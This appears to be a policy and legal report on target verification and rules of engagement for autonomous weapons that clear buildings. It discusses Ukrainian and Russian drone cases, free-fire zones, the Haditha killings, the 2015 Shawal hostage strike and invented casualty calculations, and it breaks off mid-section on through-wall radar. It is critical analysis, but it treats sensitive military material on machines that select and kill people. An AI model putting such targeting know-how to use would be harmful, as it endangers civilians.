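# Target verification and rules of engagement for autonomous weapons in building-clearing operations

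## Autonomous weapons, building clearing and the rules on using force

Building clearing is the military task of entering a building and searching it room by room until no armed opponent remains. An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armies already buy small drones that explore the inside of buildings, and at least one arms company, Elbit Systems of Israel, markets an indoor drone, the Lanius, that can carry an explosive charge. A machine permitted to fire at anyone it detects could kill civilians or hostages whose presence nobody outside suspected. Target verification and rules of engagement are meant to prevent this. Target verification is the set of steps a force takes before firing to establish that it may lawfully attack a target. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when, against whom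 and how its members may use force.

In a hypothetical case, soldiers outside a two-storey house on the edge of a contested town have come under fire from an upstairs window. They know that at least two fighters are inside, but not that a family of four is sheltering in the back room downstairs, or that the fighters are holding a hostage, who wears ordinary clothes and stands a metre from one of them. The soldiers send in a machine with a camera, a heat sensor and a weapon. It first detects a warm, upright shape behind a half-open door.

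Armies want a machine to go first because a soldier who comes through a door or up a staircase is often visible to whoever is waiting there before he can see them, and he may not know how many people are inside. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Autonomous Tactical Airborne Drone*, a product page from the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, says that sending troops to clear rooms "often results in fatalities of soldiers and innocent civilians". Civilians are at risk partly because frightened people with only a moment to decide sometimes shoot the wrong person, and an army can accept the loss of a machine. The product, a Shield AI quadcopter, explores indoor spaces on its own, avoids obstacles, and sends a map and live video back to the soldiers. The page doesn't mention a weapon on it.

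### What makes a weapon autonomous

Shield AI's quadcopter flies autonomously, but that does not make it an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as those that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". Engaging a target means applying force to it. After a person activates the weapon, sensor readings trigger the attack when they match a target profile, which is a general pattern such as a shape, a heat signature or a speed. The definition excludes autonomy in navigation alone and "locking on" to a target that somebody has already defined.

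The US Defense Department uses similar wording. Its Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, provided they can attack without the operator's input. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) from the Washington research institute CSIS.

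Both definitions depend on what the human does. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that the American categories are based on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and that the weapon's technical sophistication is secondary. A crude device that fires at anything warm would therefore be an autonomous weapon, while a drone with excellent AI that finds its own way to a bedroom and recognises a rifle would not be, if a soldier must press a button before it fires.

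Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think this standard view is too broad to be useful because it includes landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. They also object to the definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that a group of government experts agreed in Geneva in 2026. It covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which can include a weapon built only to hit equipment if debris falls on a town. Their complaint is fair as a point about drafting, but the broad definition works well enough for a machine inside a house, because the uncertainty there is about who chose the person it fires at.

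Much of the confusion in news reports comes from what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and designates a target, and software steers the drone through the final seconds even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, both Russia and Ukraine use this routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. A person still chose each target in those strikes, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target and may not know what it is, or exactly when and where the strike will come. In the house, the soldiers would have approved an attack on "fighters inside" and would learn afterwards whom the machine had classified as a fighter.

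This report also distinguishes three degrees of human involvement. Under human approval, the weapon cannot fire until a person authorises each engagement. For example, a soldier outside sees the shape behind a door on a screen and approves or refuses the shot. Under human supervision, the weapon may fire on its own while a person watches and can stop it. To prevent a mistaken shot, that person has to notice the error and react before the weapon fires, and indoors there may be almost no time to do so. A weapon may also operate without approval or supervision, either because its designers never provided for them or because walls have cut the radio link. If a supervised weapon is still permitted to fire after losing the link, it becomes unsupervised without anyone having decided that it should.

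US targeting doctrine may be moving from human approval to human supervision. Bloomberg reviewed a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. According to Bloomberg's report, as relayed in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision describes humans initiating actions in current practice and envisages a future in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

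Clearing a building would be an unusual use of an autonomous weapon today. According to the ICRC, militaries generally use such weapons only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars or warships. Most of the time they use them where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. A weapon used to clear a building would move around and aim at people, some of them residents, and its operator might lose sight of it as soon as it turned a corner.

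### The legal duties behind every shot

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to soldiers whatever weapon they send into a building. The most relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules as binding customary law.

Under the basic duty of distinction, attackers must distinguish between civilians and combatants and may direct attacks only at combatants and other military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. So the soldiers may attack the fighters but not the family or the hostage. The fighters commit a crime by taking a hostage, but this does not release the soldiers from any duty towards that hostage.

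When there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. If a thermal sensor detects a person behind a door and nothing else is known about them, the attacker must therefore treat them as a civilian.

The Protocol also obliges those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, including the danger to the attacker and the time available. A force that can wait and look again must therefore do more to verify a target than a soldier under fire in a corridor.

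Proportionality applies once there is a lawful target. An attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Because the judgement rests on expected harm, it gives little protection to people whom verification has missed. The soldiers in the example would give no weight to the family in the back room, because they do not know it is there.

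An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A child's voice from a back room would be a reason to stop. For that to work, a person must hear the voice or the machine must respond to it correctly, and the attack must stop in time.

Finally, nobody may attack a person who is hors de combat ("out of the fight"). The term covers captives, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. One of the upstairs fighters may be a lawful target when the machine enters and a protected person half a minute later, when he drops his rifle or loses consciousness, even though his shape and body heat will have changed very little.

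In the ICRC's view, human commanders and combatants must make these judgements. They may hand technical tasks to a machine, but they must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that decision. This is difficult in building clearing because the commander makes the judgement outside, before the machine goes in, and most of the relevant facts emerge afterwards.

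All this assumes an armed conflict. A police unit that storms a house to free a hostage works under human rights law, which allows lethal force in far fewer cases.

### Rules of engagement, positive identification and hostile intent

When deciding whether to fire, soldiers follow rules of engagement and rarely consult a treaty. Lawyers and commanders write these rules for a particular operation, and individual soldiers often receive them as a short card. Some countries treat the rules as guidance and others as binding orders. Many are secret, although the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in San Remo, Italy, publishes a handbook that several states have used as a model.

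Rules of engagement cannot permit what the law forbids, but they are often stricter than the law, for political reasons or to spare civilians. An order to fire on an ambulance carrying wounded people is unlawful even if the rules of engagement include it. Likewise, a shot that the law forbids remains unlawful even if an autonomous weapon's software settings permit it.

Many rules of engagement require positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a lawful one. The standard has no fixed percentage. The separate legal duty to verify requires doing what is feasible to find out whether a target is lawful, while positive identification sets the level of certainty that must be reached. A soldier who has done everything feasible but is still not reasonably certain that the person behind a door is a lawful target is not permitted to fire under these rules.

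The ground for firing determines what the soldier must be reasonably certain of. If commanders have declared an armed group hostile, soldiers may attack its members whatever they are doing, unless they are hors de combat, so the soldier must be reasonably certain that the person is a member. Otherwise the usual ground is conduct, either a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent means signs that an attack is imminent, such as a man raising a rifle towards the soldiers. Intent is much harder to judge, because the soldier must predict someone else's next movement, and people in a dark house make sudden movements for many reasons.

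A shoot-on-detection rule drops both tests by permitting fire at any person detected in an area without first establishing who that person is or what he is doing. Such a rule might look defensible if somebody had already established that only fighters were inside. Otherwise, it treats people whose status is in doubt as targets, when the law requires the attacker to treat them as civilians.

### Documented attacks from 2024 to 2026

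Three events from the war in Ukraine come up in almost every recent discussion of autonomous weapons. They differ considerably in how much autonomy has been established.

The earliest is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. New Scientist first reported it on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. In his account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front with no operator connection or video link, searched for targets and attacked them. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".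 Kokhanovskyy said of the mode, "Everything it sees will be killed," which is a shoot-on-detection rule applied to a stretch of front line.

If the account is accurate, the test meets both the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definition. But the only source is a man who sells drones, and the deaths were inferred from what pilots saw later. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially maintains that it fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. The journal adds that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. That can hardly be right as worded, since the defence ministry openly advertises AI guidance in the last seconds of a strike. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which fits the practice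 better. It also reports that officials at the press event spoke of talks with defence companies about relaxing the rule. Some later writing omits the caveats about the test. For example, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the deaths of at least two combatants as fact.

The evidence is better for the Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the New York Times reconstructed in an investigation published on 24 August. Operators launched about six small Molniya drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian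 drone with fully autonomous targeting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile outlet's summary of the investigation, gives the grounds for calling the drones autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and they sent no radio signals in flight. Investigators found unencrypted Nvidia minicomputers inside, so specialists could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code listing what it had been trained to attack. The drone's final target was probably a propane tank.

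Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Their account has some outside support, since reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones and photographed the modules, which Nvidia confirmed from the pictures were its Jetson Orin product. As Meduza notes, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. It seems likely that software made the final choice of target, though a court would want to examine the code.

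Even on the reading that gives the software the largest role, its choice was limited, because people had picked the petrol station and the software only picked an object there. As far as the evidence shows, it was not looking for people, so it did not mistake the three civilians for fighters. They died because the drone missed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz sums up the problem of responsibility by saying that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The case shows that a weapon can kill bystanders who play no part in its targeting logic, but it does not test whether a machine can tell a civilian from a fighter, as it would have to when clearing a house.

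The third event involved ground robots. In a post on 14 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position using only ground robots and aerial drones, that the Russian soldiers there had surrendered, and that Ukraine had suffered no losses. The Ukrainian-language service of Voice of America reported that he gave no further details. Nothing in the announcement indicates that a machine chose a target. People may have steered every robot by remote control, in which case a person watching a screen recognised the surrender. The episode is good evidence that an army can take ground and prisoners without sending soldiers in first, but it provides almost no evidence about autonomous weapons.

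None of the three is a confirmed case of an autonomous weapon killing people inside a building without human approval. The Bakhmut test took place in open country, the Zaporizhzhia drone exploded against an outside wall, and nobody has established that the robots of April 2026 acted autonomously or that the position was a building. (Mines have to be left out of this count. They fit the ICRC's definition, and they have killed people in houses in many wars.)

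Such a killing may have happened without being reported. Small Wars Journal observes that a weapon that works without a data link may leave no operator's log or video. An army that had used one in a house would also have little reason to announce it. The Bakhmut test stayed out of the news for two years. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could reconstruct the targeting only because some of the drones failed to explode and their makers had left the computers unencrypted.

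## What happens when everyone detected may be shot

Under a shoot-on-detection rule, a commander first declares an area hostile, which may be a stretch of front line, a street or a single house. When a soldier or sensor then detects a person there, the soldier or weapon fires. Nobody checks who the person is before firing, because the declaration is assumed to have settled that.

Declaring a house hostile cannot establish whether a particular person inside is an enemy. The commander may have very good reasons to believe that fighters are inside, such as shots from an upstairs window or a tip that they sleep there, but those reasons are not evidence about the person in the back bedroom. The rule treats everyone in the house as an enemy because enemies are believed to be there.

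Two lawful practices make it easy to overlook the mistake of treating everyone detected as a target. Commanders may declare an armed group hostile, but a soldier must still establish that the person in front of him belongs to it. A house from which fighters are shooting can also become a military objective, so a proportionate attack on the building may be lawful. Neither practice makes the residents lawful targets. Under Additional Protocol I, a civilian population remains civilian even when there are fighters among it.

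For an autonomous weapon, the three steps are a map boundary, a person detector and permission to fire. A weapon built this way could kill a whole family inside the boundary without malfunctioning.

### Free-fire zones

The best-known precedent is the free-fire zone of the Vietnam War, where US forces treated anyone unidentified as an enemy, assuming that friendly people had left. Simons, who reported from Vietnam, recalls in *Free Fire Zones* that US commanders received wallet-size cards urging care with firepower in populated areas. The Pentagon hoped the cards would stop jittery soldiers from declaring a suspect village a free-fire zone and destroying it. The cards often stayed in a pocket, unread, and investigators found "all too often" that the zones had been peaceful.

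International law contains no such category. The ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 1*, a collection of treaty texts and state practice, opens with Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, which imposes the duty of distinction "at all times". The article makes no exception for particular places, and a commander cannot create one by drawing a line on a map, because the protection belongs to the person. If everyone inside the line really is a fighter, soldiers may attack them for that reason and the zone adds nothing. If some are civilians, the zone is no defence. (Military planners also use "free-fire area" in a narrower sense, for ground into which units may shoot without first coordinating with headquarters. That saves a radio call but removes no legal duty.)

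Such a rule also distorts the evidence about its results. If everyone in the zone counts as an enemy, everyone who dies there is reported as a dead enemy, and the operation looks like a success. Guenter Lewy, a historian of the Vietnam War, estimated that about a third of the people whom US and South Vietnamese forces counted as enemy dead were civilians, though any such estimate is rough. He thought free-fire zones were an important reason. An autonomous weapon could distort the evidence in the same way. If its only criterion were "person detected", its log would show no errors, no matter whom it had shot.

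### A house with ten people in it

This example and its figures are invented. A house holds two fighters and eight civilians, one of whom is a hostage. A machine searches the house and detects each person with probability 0.9.

If the machine fires at everyone it detects, it fires at an average of 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 civilians and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 fighters. Four out of five of these people are civilians, the same proportion as in the house. A better detector would increase the number of civilians fired at, because a machine that detected everyone would fire at all eight.

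Now suppose the machine has to identify people before firing. It correctly recognises 90% of the fighters it detects and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians as fighters. On average, it then fires at 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 fighters and 7.2 × 0.05 = 0.36 civilians. Compared with shooting everyone detected, identification spares 38 civilians for every additional fighter it misses.

The figure of 0.36 is an average over many such houses. In any one house, each civilian has a 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% chance of coming under fire. The chance that all eight escape is 0.955⁸, or about 69%, so there is about a 31% chance that the machine fires at one or more civilians.

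On average, the machine fires at 1.98 people, of whom 0.36, or 18%, are civilians. The system misjudges only 5% of the civilians it detects, but the civilian share of the people it shoots at also depends heavily on who was in the house, which statisticians call the base-rate effect. There are four civilians for every fighter, and the system flags 90% of the fighters it detects, so it fires at 4 × 0.05/0.9 civilians per fighter, or two civilians for every nine fighters.

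When the mix is reversed to eight fighters and two civilians, the same machine fires on average at 6.48 fighters and 0.09 civilians. The civilian share of the people it fires at falls to about 1.4%, although the machine is no more accurate.

| People in the house | Rule | Fighters under fire (average) | Civilians under fire (average) | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 fighters, 8 civilians | Shoot on detection | 1.8 | 7.2 | 80% |
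| 2 fighters, 8 civilians | Identify first | 1.62 | 0.36 | 18% |
| 8 fighters, 2 civilians | Shoot on detection | 7.2 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 8 fighters, 2 civilians | Identify first | 6.48 | 0.09 | 1.4% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same 90% and 5% for both houses. A commander could not tell from those figures alone how many of the people under fire would be civilians. He would also need some idea of who was inside, which he often lacks.

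The 31% figure also assumes that the machine's errors are independent, meaning that wrongly flagging one civilian makes it no more likely to flag the next. In a real house, errors would probably cluster, since the same darkness and dust affect everyone in a room. If the machine flagged every civilian it detected in the 5% of houses with the worst conditions, and none in the rest, it would still fire at an average of 0.36 civilians per house. The chance of it firing at one or more civilians would fall from 31% to 5%, but in a bad house it would fire at about seven of the eight.

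Error rates would also differ between people. If the hostage stands so close to a fighter that the machine flags him half the time, and the other seven civilians are each still flagged 5% of the time, the civilian share of those flagged rises from 18% to 32%. Tests would have to include people in his position to produce reliable error rates.

All these figures count only the people the machine aims at. On average, it fails to detect one of the ten. A child asleep under a blanket may go undetected and still die when a bullet passes through an interior wall or an explosive charge goes off in the next room. The machine may also correctly identify someone as a civilian and then kill that person with a shot meant for somebody else.

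### Haditha, 19 November 2005

The closest well-documented human counterpart is the killing of 24 Iraqis by US Marines in Haditha, a town in western Iraq. On the morning of 19 November 2005, a roadside bomb hit a Marine convoy, killing one Marine, Miguel Terrazas, and wounding two others. Marines from his squad killed the 24 over the next few hours. Five were men who had got out of a taxi, and most of the others died inside four houses, according to Bowman's *Multiple Failures to Report Haditha Deaths*. Ten or eleven of the dead were women and children, depending on the published count.

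The men from the taxi died first. According to one account in Frontline's *Rules of Engagement* (2008), a US television documentary, the rules at the time allowed Marines to treat men of military age who fled the scene of a bombing as insurgents. That combination of sex, age and movement is close to what engineers would call a target profile. The five men had no weapons or explosives, and whether they ran is still disputed. The BBC's *Two US marines implicated in killing family in notorious Iraq war shooting*, published twenty years after the killings, describes them as a driver and four students on their way to college.

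The squad leader, Staff Sergeant Frank Wuterich, said that he then heard small-arms fire from a nearby house. His platoon commander, Lieutenant William Kallop, ordered him to clear the house and let him decide how. Wuterich had never cleared a house in combat. The Los Angeles Times' *Court-martial advised for Marine* quotes him as saying that he told the three men with him something like "shoot first and ask questions later".

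One of the three, Lance Corporal Stephen Tatum, said his squad leader had told him to treat the house as hostile. He heard what he took to be someone readying a Kalashnikov and threw a grenade into the room. He said that in the dust and smoke he "couldn't really make out much more than targets". Three men, two women and a child died. Iman Walid, who was nine, told Frontline that the Marines killed her father and grandfather and then threw a grenade into the hall where the family was sitting.

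The team went on to a second house because a Marine had shouted that someone was running, and Wuterich thought the runner could have gone nowhere else. Because of this inference about one unseen man, they again used grenades and fired into the rooms, killing a man, two women and five children.

#### What the Marines said about their rules

Wuterich maintained from the start that his men had followed the rules of engagement. In 2006 his lawyer said they had used grenades and "clearing fire" before entering rooms, according to the legal news service JURIST's *Marine says Haditha killings were unintentional, rules of engagement followed*. At the hearings, prosecutors argued that the Marines had to identify each target positively and that nobody could declare an entire house hostile. The defence replied with examples of training in which Marines had declared entire houses hostile. Kallop later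 testified for the prosecution but helped the defence. Fox News' *Marine accepts plea deal in Iraqi civilian deaths* reports that he said the house had been declared hostile, which Marines at the time took to mean they could attack without hesitation.

The two sides also disagreed about training. Defence lawyers said the Marines had learned to clear a hostile house with blunt force, whereas a police team might have announced itself or waited. Colonel John Ewers, a Marine lawyer involved early in the investigation, told Frontline that this was "a cop-out", since all Marines learn to tell civilians from insurgents. Lieutenant Colonel Paul Ware, who presided over the pre-trial hearings, was closer to the defence's view in Tatum's case. ABA Journal's *Haditha Actions Due to Training, Report Says* quotes his conclusion that Tatum fired "because of his training and the circumstances he was placed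 in", not for revenge.

When Wuterich pleaded guilty, he admitted that he had not positively identified his targets, although his training required it. He also acknowledged that his squad had taken no gunfire during the 45-minute raid on the houses and had found no weapons there. He had reason to say what the plea bargain required, but the admission contradicted what he had maintained for six years. It suggests that his training did include positive identification and that his order led his men to skip it.

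The same squad handled a third house differently. About three hours after the bomb, by the Marines' account, they went to investigate suspicious activity, found only women and children, and asked where the men were. In a fourth house nearby, Lance Corporal Justin Sharratt and Wuterich shot four brothers. Sharratt said one of them had pointed a Kalashnikov at him, which would be a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent. Relatives swore that the Marines had led the men inside and executed them, but forensic evidence counted against this. Ware concluded that Sharratt had complied with the rules of engagement, according to JURIST's *Haditha investigator recommends dismissing charges against US Marine* (2007). If Sharratt's account is true, he fired because of what he saw one man doing, whereas the Marines in the first two houses fired at people because of the house they were in.

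#### The Bargewell inquiry and the prosecutions

The Marine Corps announced the next day that a roadside bomb had killed 15 civilians. A bomb squad, an intelligence team and a foot patrol had all been to the scene, but none properly reported what they found. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Haditha Killings Were Justified, Sergeant Says* (2006), one sergeant who went from house to house and saw some two dozen bodies, including women and children, swore that the shootings looked like an appropriate response to an insurgent attack. The military began to investigate only in early 2006, after a *Time* reporter started asking questions.

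Army Major General Eldon Bargewell examined the chain of command's conduct. His 104-page report described no specific cover-up but found that nobody at any level had been interested in investigating, according to White's *Haditha massacre report criticizes Marines’ leaders*. JURIST's *Haditha inquiry finds ‘serious misconduct’ at all US Marine levels* quotes passages in which Bargewell wrote that any reasonable person who knew of the events would have inquired further, and attributed many of the inaccurate reports to negligence, some of it wilful.

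Bargewell traced the silence to commanders' tendency to regard civilian deaths, even many at once, as routine and as what the insurgents intended. Their statements suggested to him that they saw such deaths as "just the cost of doing business", as Editor & Publisher's *Wash Post Gets Scathing Military Report on Haditha Massacre* quotes him. The top Marine commander in Iraq, Major General Stephen Johnson, told him that the deaths were "simply a cost of that battle". Bargewell thought that such remarks could lead Marines to see all Iraqis as the enemy, according to Washington Examiner's *Marines may be ‘guilty of dereliction of duty’*. A free-fire zone rests on the same assumption, although he found it in officers' attitudes and not in a written order.

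In December 2006 prosecutors charged four enlisted men with unpremeditated murder and four officers for failing to report or investigate the deaths. No court convicted anyone of the killings. Ware found the evidence against Wuterich contradictory and the forensic work poor. He recommended a trial for negligent homicide but predicted that it would fail. Authorities dropped the charges against six of the eight Marines, and a seventh was acquitted. The military's own notice, DVIDS's *Guilty plea entered at General Court-Martial in Haditha investigation* (2012), reports that Wuterich pleaded guilty to one count of negligent dereliction of duty on 23 January 2012. The Los Angeles Times' *Marine gets no jail time in killing of 24 Iraqi civilians* reports that the judge said it was hard to imagine a worse case of that offence, but the plea bargain ruled out jail.

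At his sentencing, Wuterich said he had not meant for his men to shoot civilians, only that they should not "hesitate in the face of the enemy". I think the order was disastrous even if he was sincere, because a soldier uses that moment of hesitation to identify a person.

#### What remains disputed

The main open question is whether the Marines in the second house failed to recognise the women and children or recognised them and fired anyway. Tatum first said he couldn't see who they were because visibility was poor. He later told naval investigators that he had identified them as women and children before shooting, and that he had shot one child knowing it was a child. His lawyers claimed investigators had obtained these statements under duress, and the court disregarded the statements at Wuterich's trial. The Pulitzer Center, which published material from a later *New Yorker* investigation,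 also cites the investigators' record of Tatum's admission.

Another member of the team, Humberto Mendoza, admitted shooting an unarmed man who opened the front door. He first said that he then looked into the back bedroom, saw only women and children, and shut the door. But the BBC found a recording from Wuterich's trial in which Mendoza said he had walked about eight feet into the room. Michael Maloney, a forensic expert who had examined the house for the Navy, told the BBC that this put Mendoza where the first of two shooters had stood. Mendoza did not respond to the BBC and never faced charges. The Marine Corps says it would reopen the case only for a wealth of new and admissible evidence. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) also questions whether the deaths resulted from accidental misidentification.

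If Tatum's later statements are true, better identification would not have saved the children, because he had already identified them. Haditha would then be partly a case of deliberate killing, committed under the hostile-house order or excused by it.

### From Marines to machines

No machine chose a target at Haditha, so the case provides no error rates for autonomous weapons. The Marines were also afraid and had just seen a friend's body torn apart, and prosecutors believed that Wuterich had lost control. Machines lack such emotions, so people who favour autonomous weapons can fairly argue that software would not take revenge.

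Other factors in the killings did not depend on emotion. Wuterich's men entered the first house under an order to treat everyone inside as hostile before anyone had seen them, and they treated the next house the same way on a guess about a runner. A machine set to treat a house as hostile could kill the same people without emotion, and it could search far more houses in a morning than four men could.

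Mendoza's first account may well be false, but a person under a permissive order can still open a door, see children and close it again, as that account describes. A machine under a shoot-on-detection rule could do this only if its designers had built in the option, and it would then no longer be following that rule.

Bing West, a retired Marine who followed the case, said that troops who see women and children should stop if they have not lost anybody. Wuterich's defence argued that he had to pursue the threat into the second house even if he had already seen dead civilians in the first. But a commander who learned of those deaths should have expected to find more families in the houses along that road. A weapon whose detector checks only for human shapes would enter the next house exactly as before.

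### The military case for permissive rules

Soldiers have serious reasons for wanting permissive rules. On the same day in Haditha, another squad from the same company entered an insurgent safe house and fought at a range of five or six feet. About nine of its twelve men were injured. A Marine who pauses in a doorway to identify someone may die there, and the law allows for that danger by requiring only feasible precautions. Wuterich said at his preliminary hearing that hesitation would have got him and his three men killed. He was wrong about the house, but his fear was reasonable because other houses in the town did contain gunmen.

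Much of this argument no longer applies when a machine goes in first. A robot that takes an extra second to identify someone may lose its camera or be destroyed, whereas a soldier in its place could be killed. Delay can still endanger people, because soldiers outside may be under fire, wounded comrades may need help, and a human team may have to go in if the fighters destroy the robot. Those are reasons to hurry, but they are weaker than a rifle pointed at the person deciding whether to fire, so they leave room for stricter firing rules.

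A second argument concerns evacuated areas, and it holds only if every civilian has actually left. Anyone still inside would then be a fighter, and identifying people one by one would waste time and give the enemy a chance to shoot. In the invented example, the house would contain no civilians, so no error rate could produce a civilian casualty.

Some of the Marines had fought in Fallujah a year earlier, after most residents had fled, and they expected Haditha to be similar. But Haditha was quiet, the insurgents had slipped away, and the families had stayed. Wuterich's team still cleared the first house "Fallujah-style", as Frontline put it. Near-certainty about each building is not enough even in an evacuated city. If a commander is 95% sure that each of the twenty houses on a street is free of civilians, and the houses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one contains civilians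 (these numbers are again invented).

Civilians who ignore a warning to leave do not lose their protection. Those who remain are often people who cannot easily leave, such as the old, the sick and their carers. One of the dead at Haditha was a man in a wheelchair. Hostages cannot leave at all, so if fighters may be holding someone in a house, an evacuation order does not guarantee that the house is free of civilians.

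## Finding out who is inside before force is used

A force outside a house has to know that a person is there before it can ask whether that person is a fighter. It therefore has to establish separately how many people are in the building, where they are, and whether any of them could be captives. Verification normally starts with somebody a soldier or sensor has already noticed, so nobody will check the identity of a hostage who has gone unnoticed in a back room.

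"There are four people inside" is easy to confuse with "we have seen four people", but it also claims that nobody else is inside and out of sight. That claim is only as reliable as the observers' chance of spotting a fifth person. The chance is high for a man who keeps stepping outside to smoke, but may be close to zero for a prisoner in a cellar or an old woman who cannot leave her bed. Most ways of finding occupants work best on people who move about, which captives, sleeping children and the sick mostly do not.

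### Watching a compound for weeks

On 15 January 2015, a CIA drone strike on a compound in Pakistan's Shawal Valley killed two aid workers who had been held hostage for more than two years, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The people behind the strike had far more time to find out who was inside than soldiers outside a house usually have.

Drones had followed four men around the compound for weeks while analysts listened to phone calls, according to *First Evidence of a Blunder* (2015), a New York Times report published by NDTV. Officials called the attack a signature strike, meaning the CIA chose the target from patterns of behaviour without knowing who the men were. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2015) describes hundreds of hours of surveillance, which was "near-continuous" in the last days. Policy required near certainty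 that al-Qaeda leaders used the compound and that the strike would harm no civilians. Earnest did not give a percentage for "near certainty". A red team, made up of analysts who had not produced the intelligence, also checked it for flaws.

Analysts were certain that a compound had exactly four occupants, according to a Washington Post report in the Press Herald, but they later watched people pull six bodies from the rubble. They were right that al-Qaeda members were inside but did not know that civilians were there too.

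US officials concluded that the hostages had either been inside since before the surveillance began or had arrived during a gap in it. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim's family* (2016), an official conceded that the surveillance was "near-persistent" but not constant. Some reports held that the captors had kept the two men underground. This fits an Italian autopsy, which found no blast wounds on Lo Porto and suggested that he had suffocated. His family's lawyer, Andrea Saccucci, found it hard to believe that anyone had kept them underground 24 hours a day for a month. His doubt is reasonable, but a roof alone would have hidden the hostages from a drone if they never went outside.

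Earnest said it was reasonable to assume that analysts would not have reached near certainty if they had detected a civilian. Their confidence therefore rested partly on not having seen one, and the long watch probably made that seem like stronger evidence than it was. Watching for longer helps only if it brings new chances of a sighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a compound holds hostages, and that half of all captors never let their hostages outside. A very long watch without a sighting rules out the captors who do let them outside, which lowers the chance to about 2.6% (0.025 ÷ 0.975). Watching from the air for more months cannot lower it further.

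The planners had reason to worry about hidden captives. Earnest said that al-Qaeda went to "tremendous lengths" to conceal its hostages. Officials also confirmed to CNN, in a report carried by Gant News, that drone surveillance had shown a possible hostage at an al-Qaeda compound the year before, but they denied that anything pointed to Weinstein or any other Westerner. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* said there was "no reason to believe" that either man was present, which may be true but does not mean there was reason to believe they were absent.

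According to The Washington Times (2015), President Obama said the strike had been fully consistent with US guidelines. If so, a force can follow a demanding procedure and still be wrong about who is inside. Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that requiring stronger proof could end such operations. He may have been right about air strikes in places that nobody on the ground could reach. But soldiers outside a house, unlike a drone crew over the Shawal Valley, can hold a sensor to the wall, send in a robot, call out, or wait.

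The planners of the 2022 strike on the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri knew that there were civilians in the building, including his family, and could take account of them. According to an official cited in The War Zone's *How The CIA’s Hit On Terror Kingpin Zawahiri Went Down*, they studied his habits and the construction of his safe house, and independent analysts reviewed the data on who lived there. Independent reviewers had also examined the Shawal intelligence, but they could only check what had been collected, which included no sign of the hostages.

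### Sensing people through a wall

Radar waves pass through many building materials and bounce off the people behind them. A sensor can then detect changes from one echo to the next. Walking produces large changes, while someone sitting still produces small ones, mostly from breathing.

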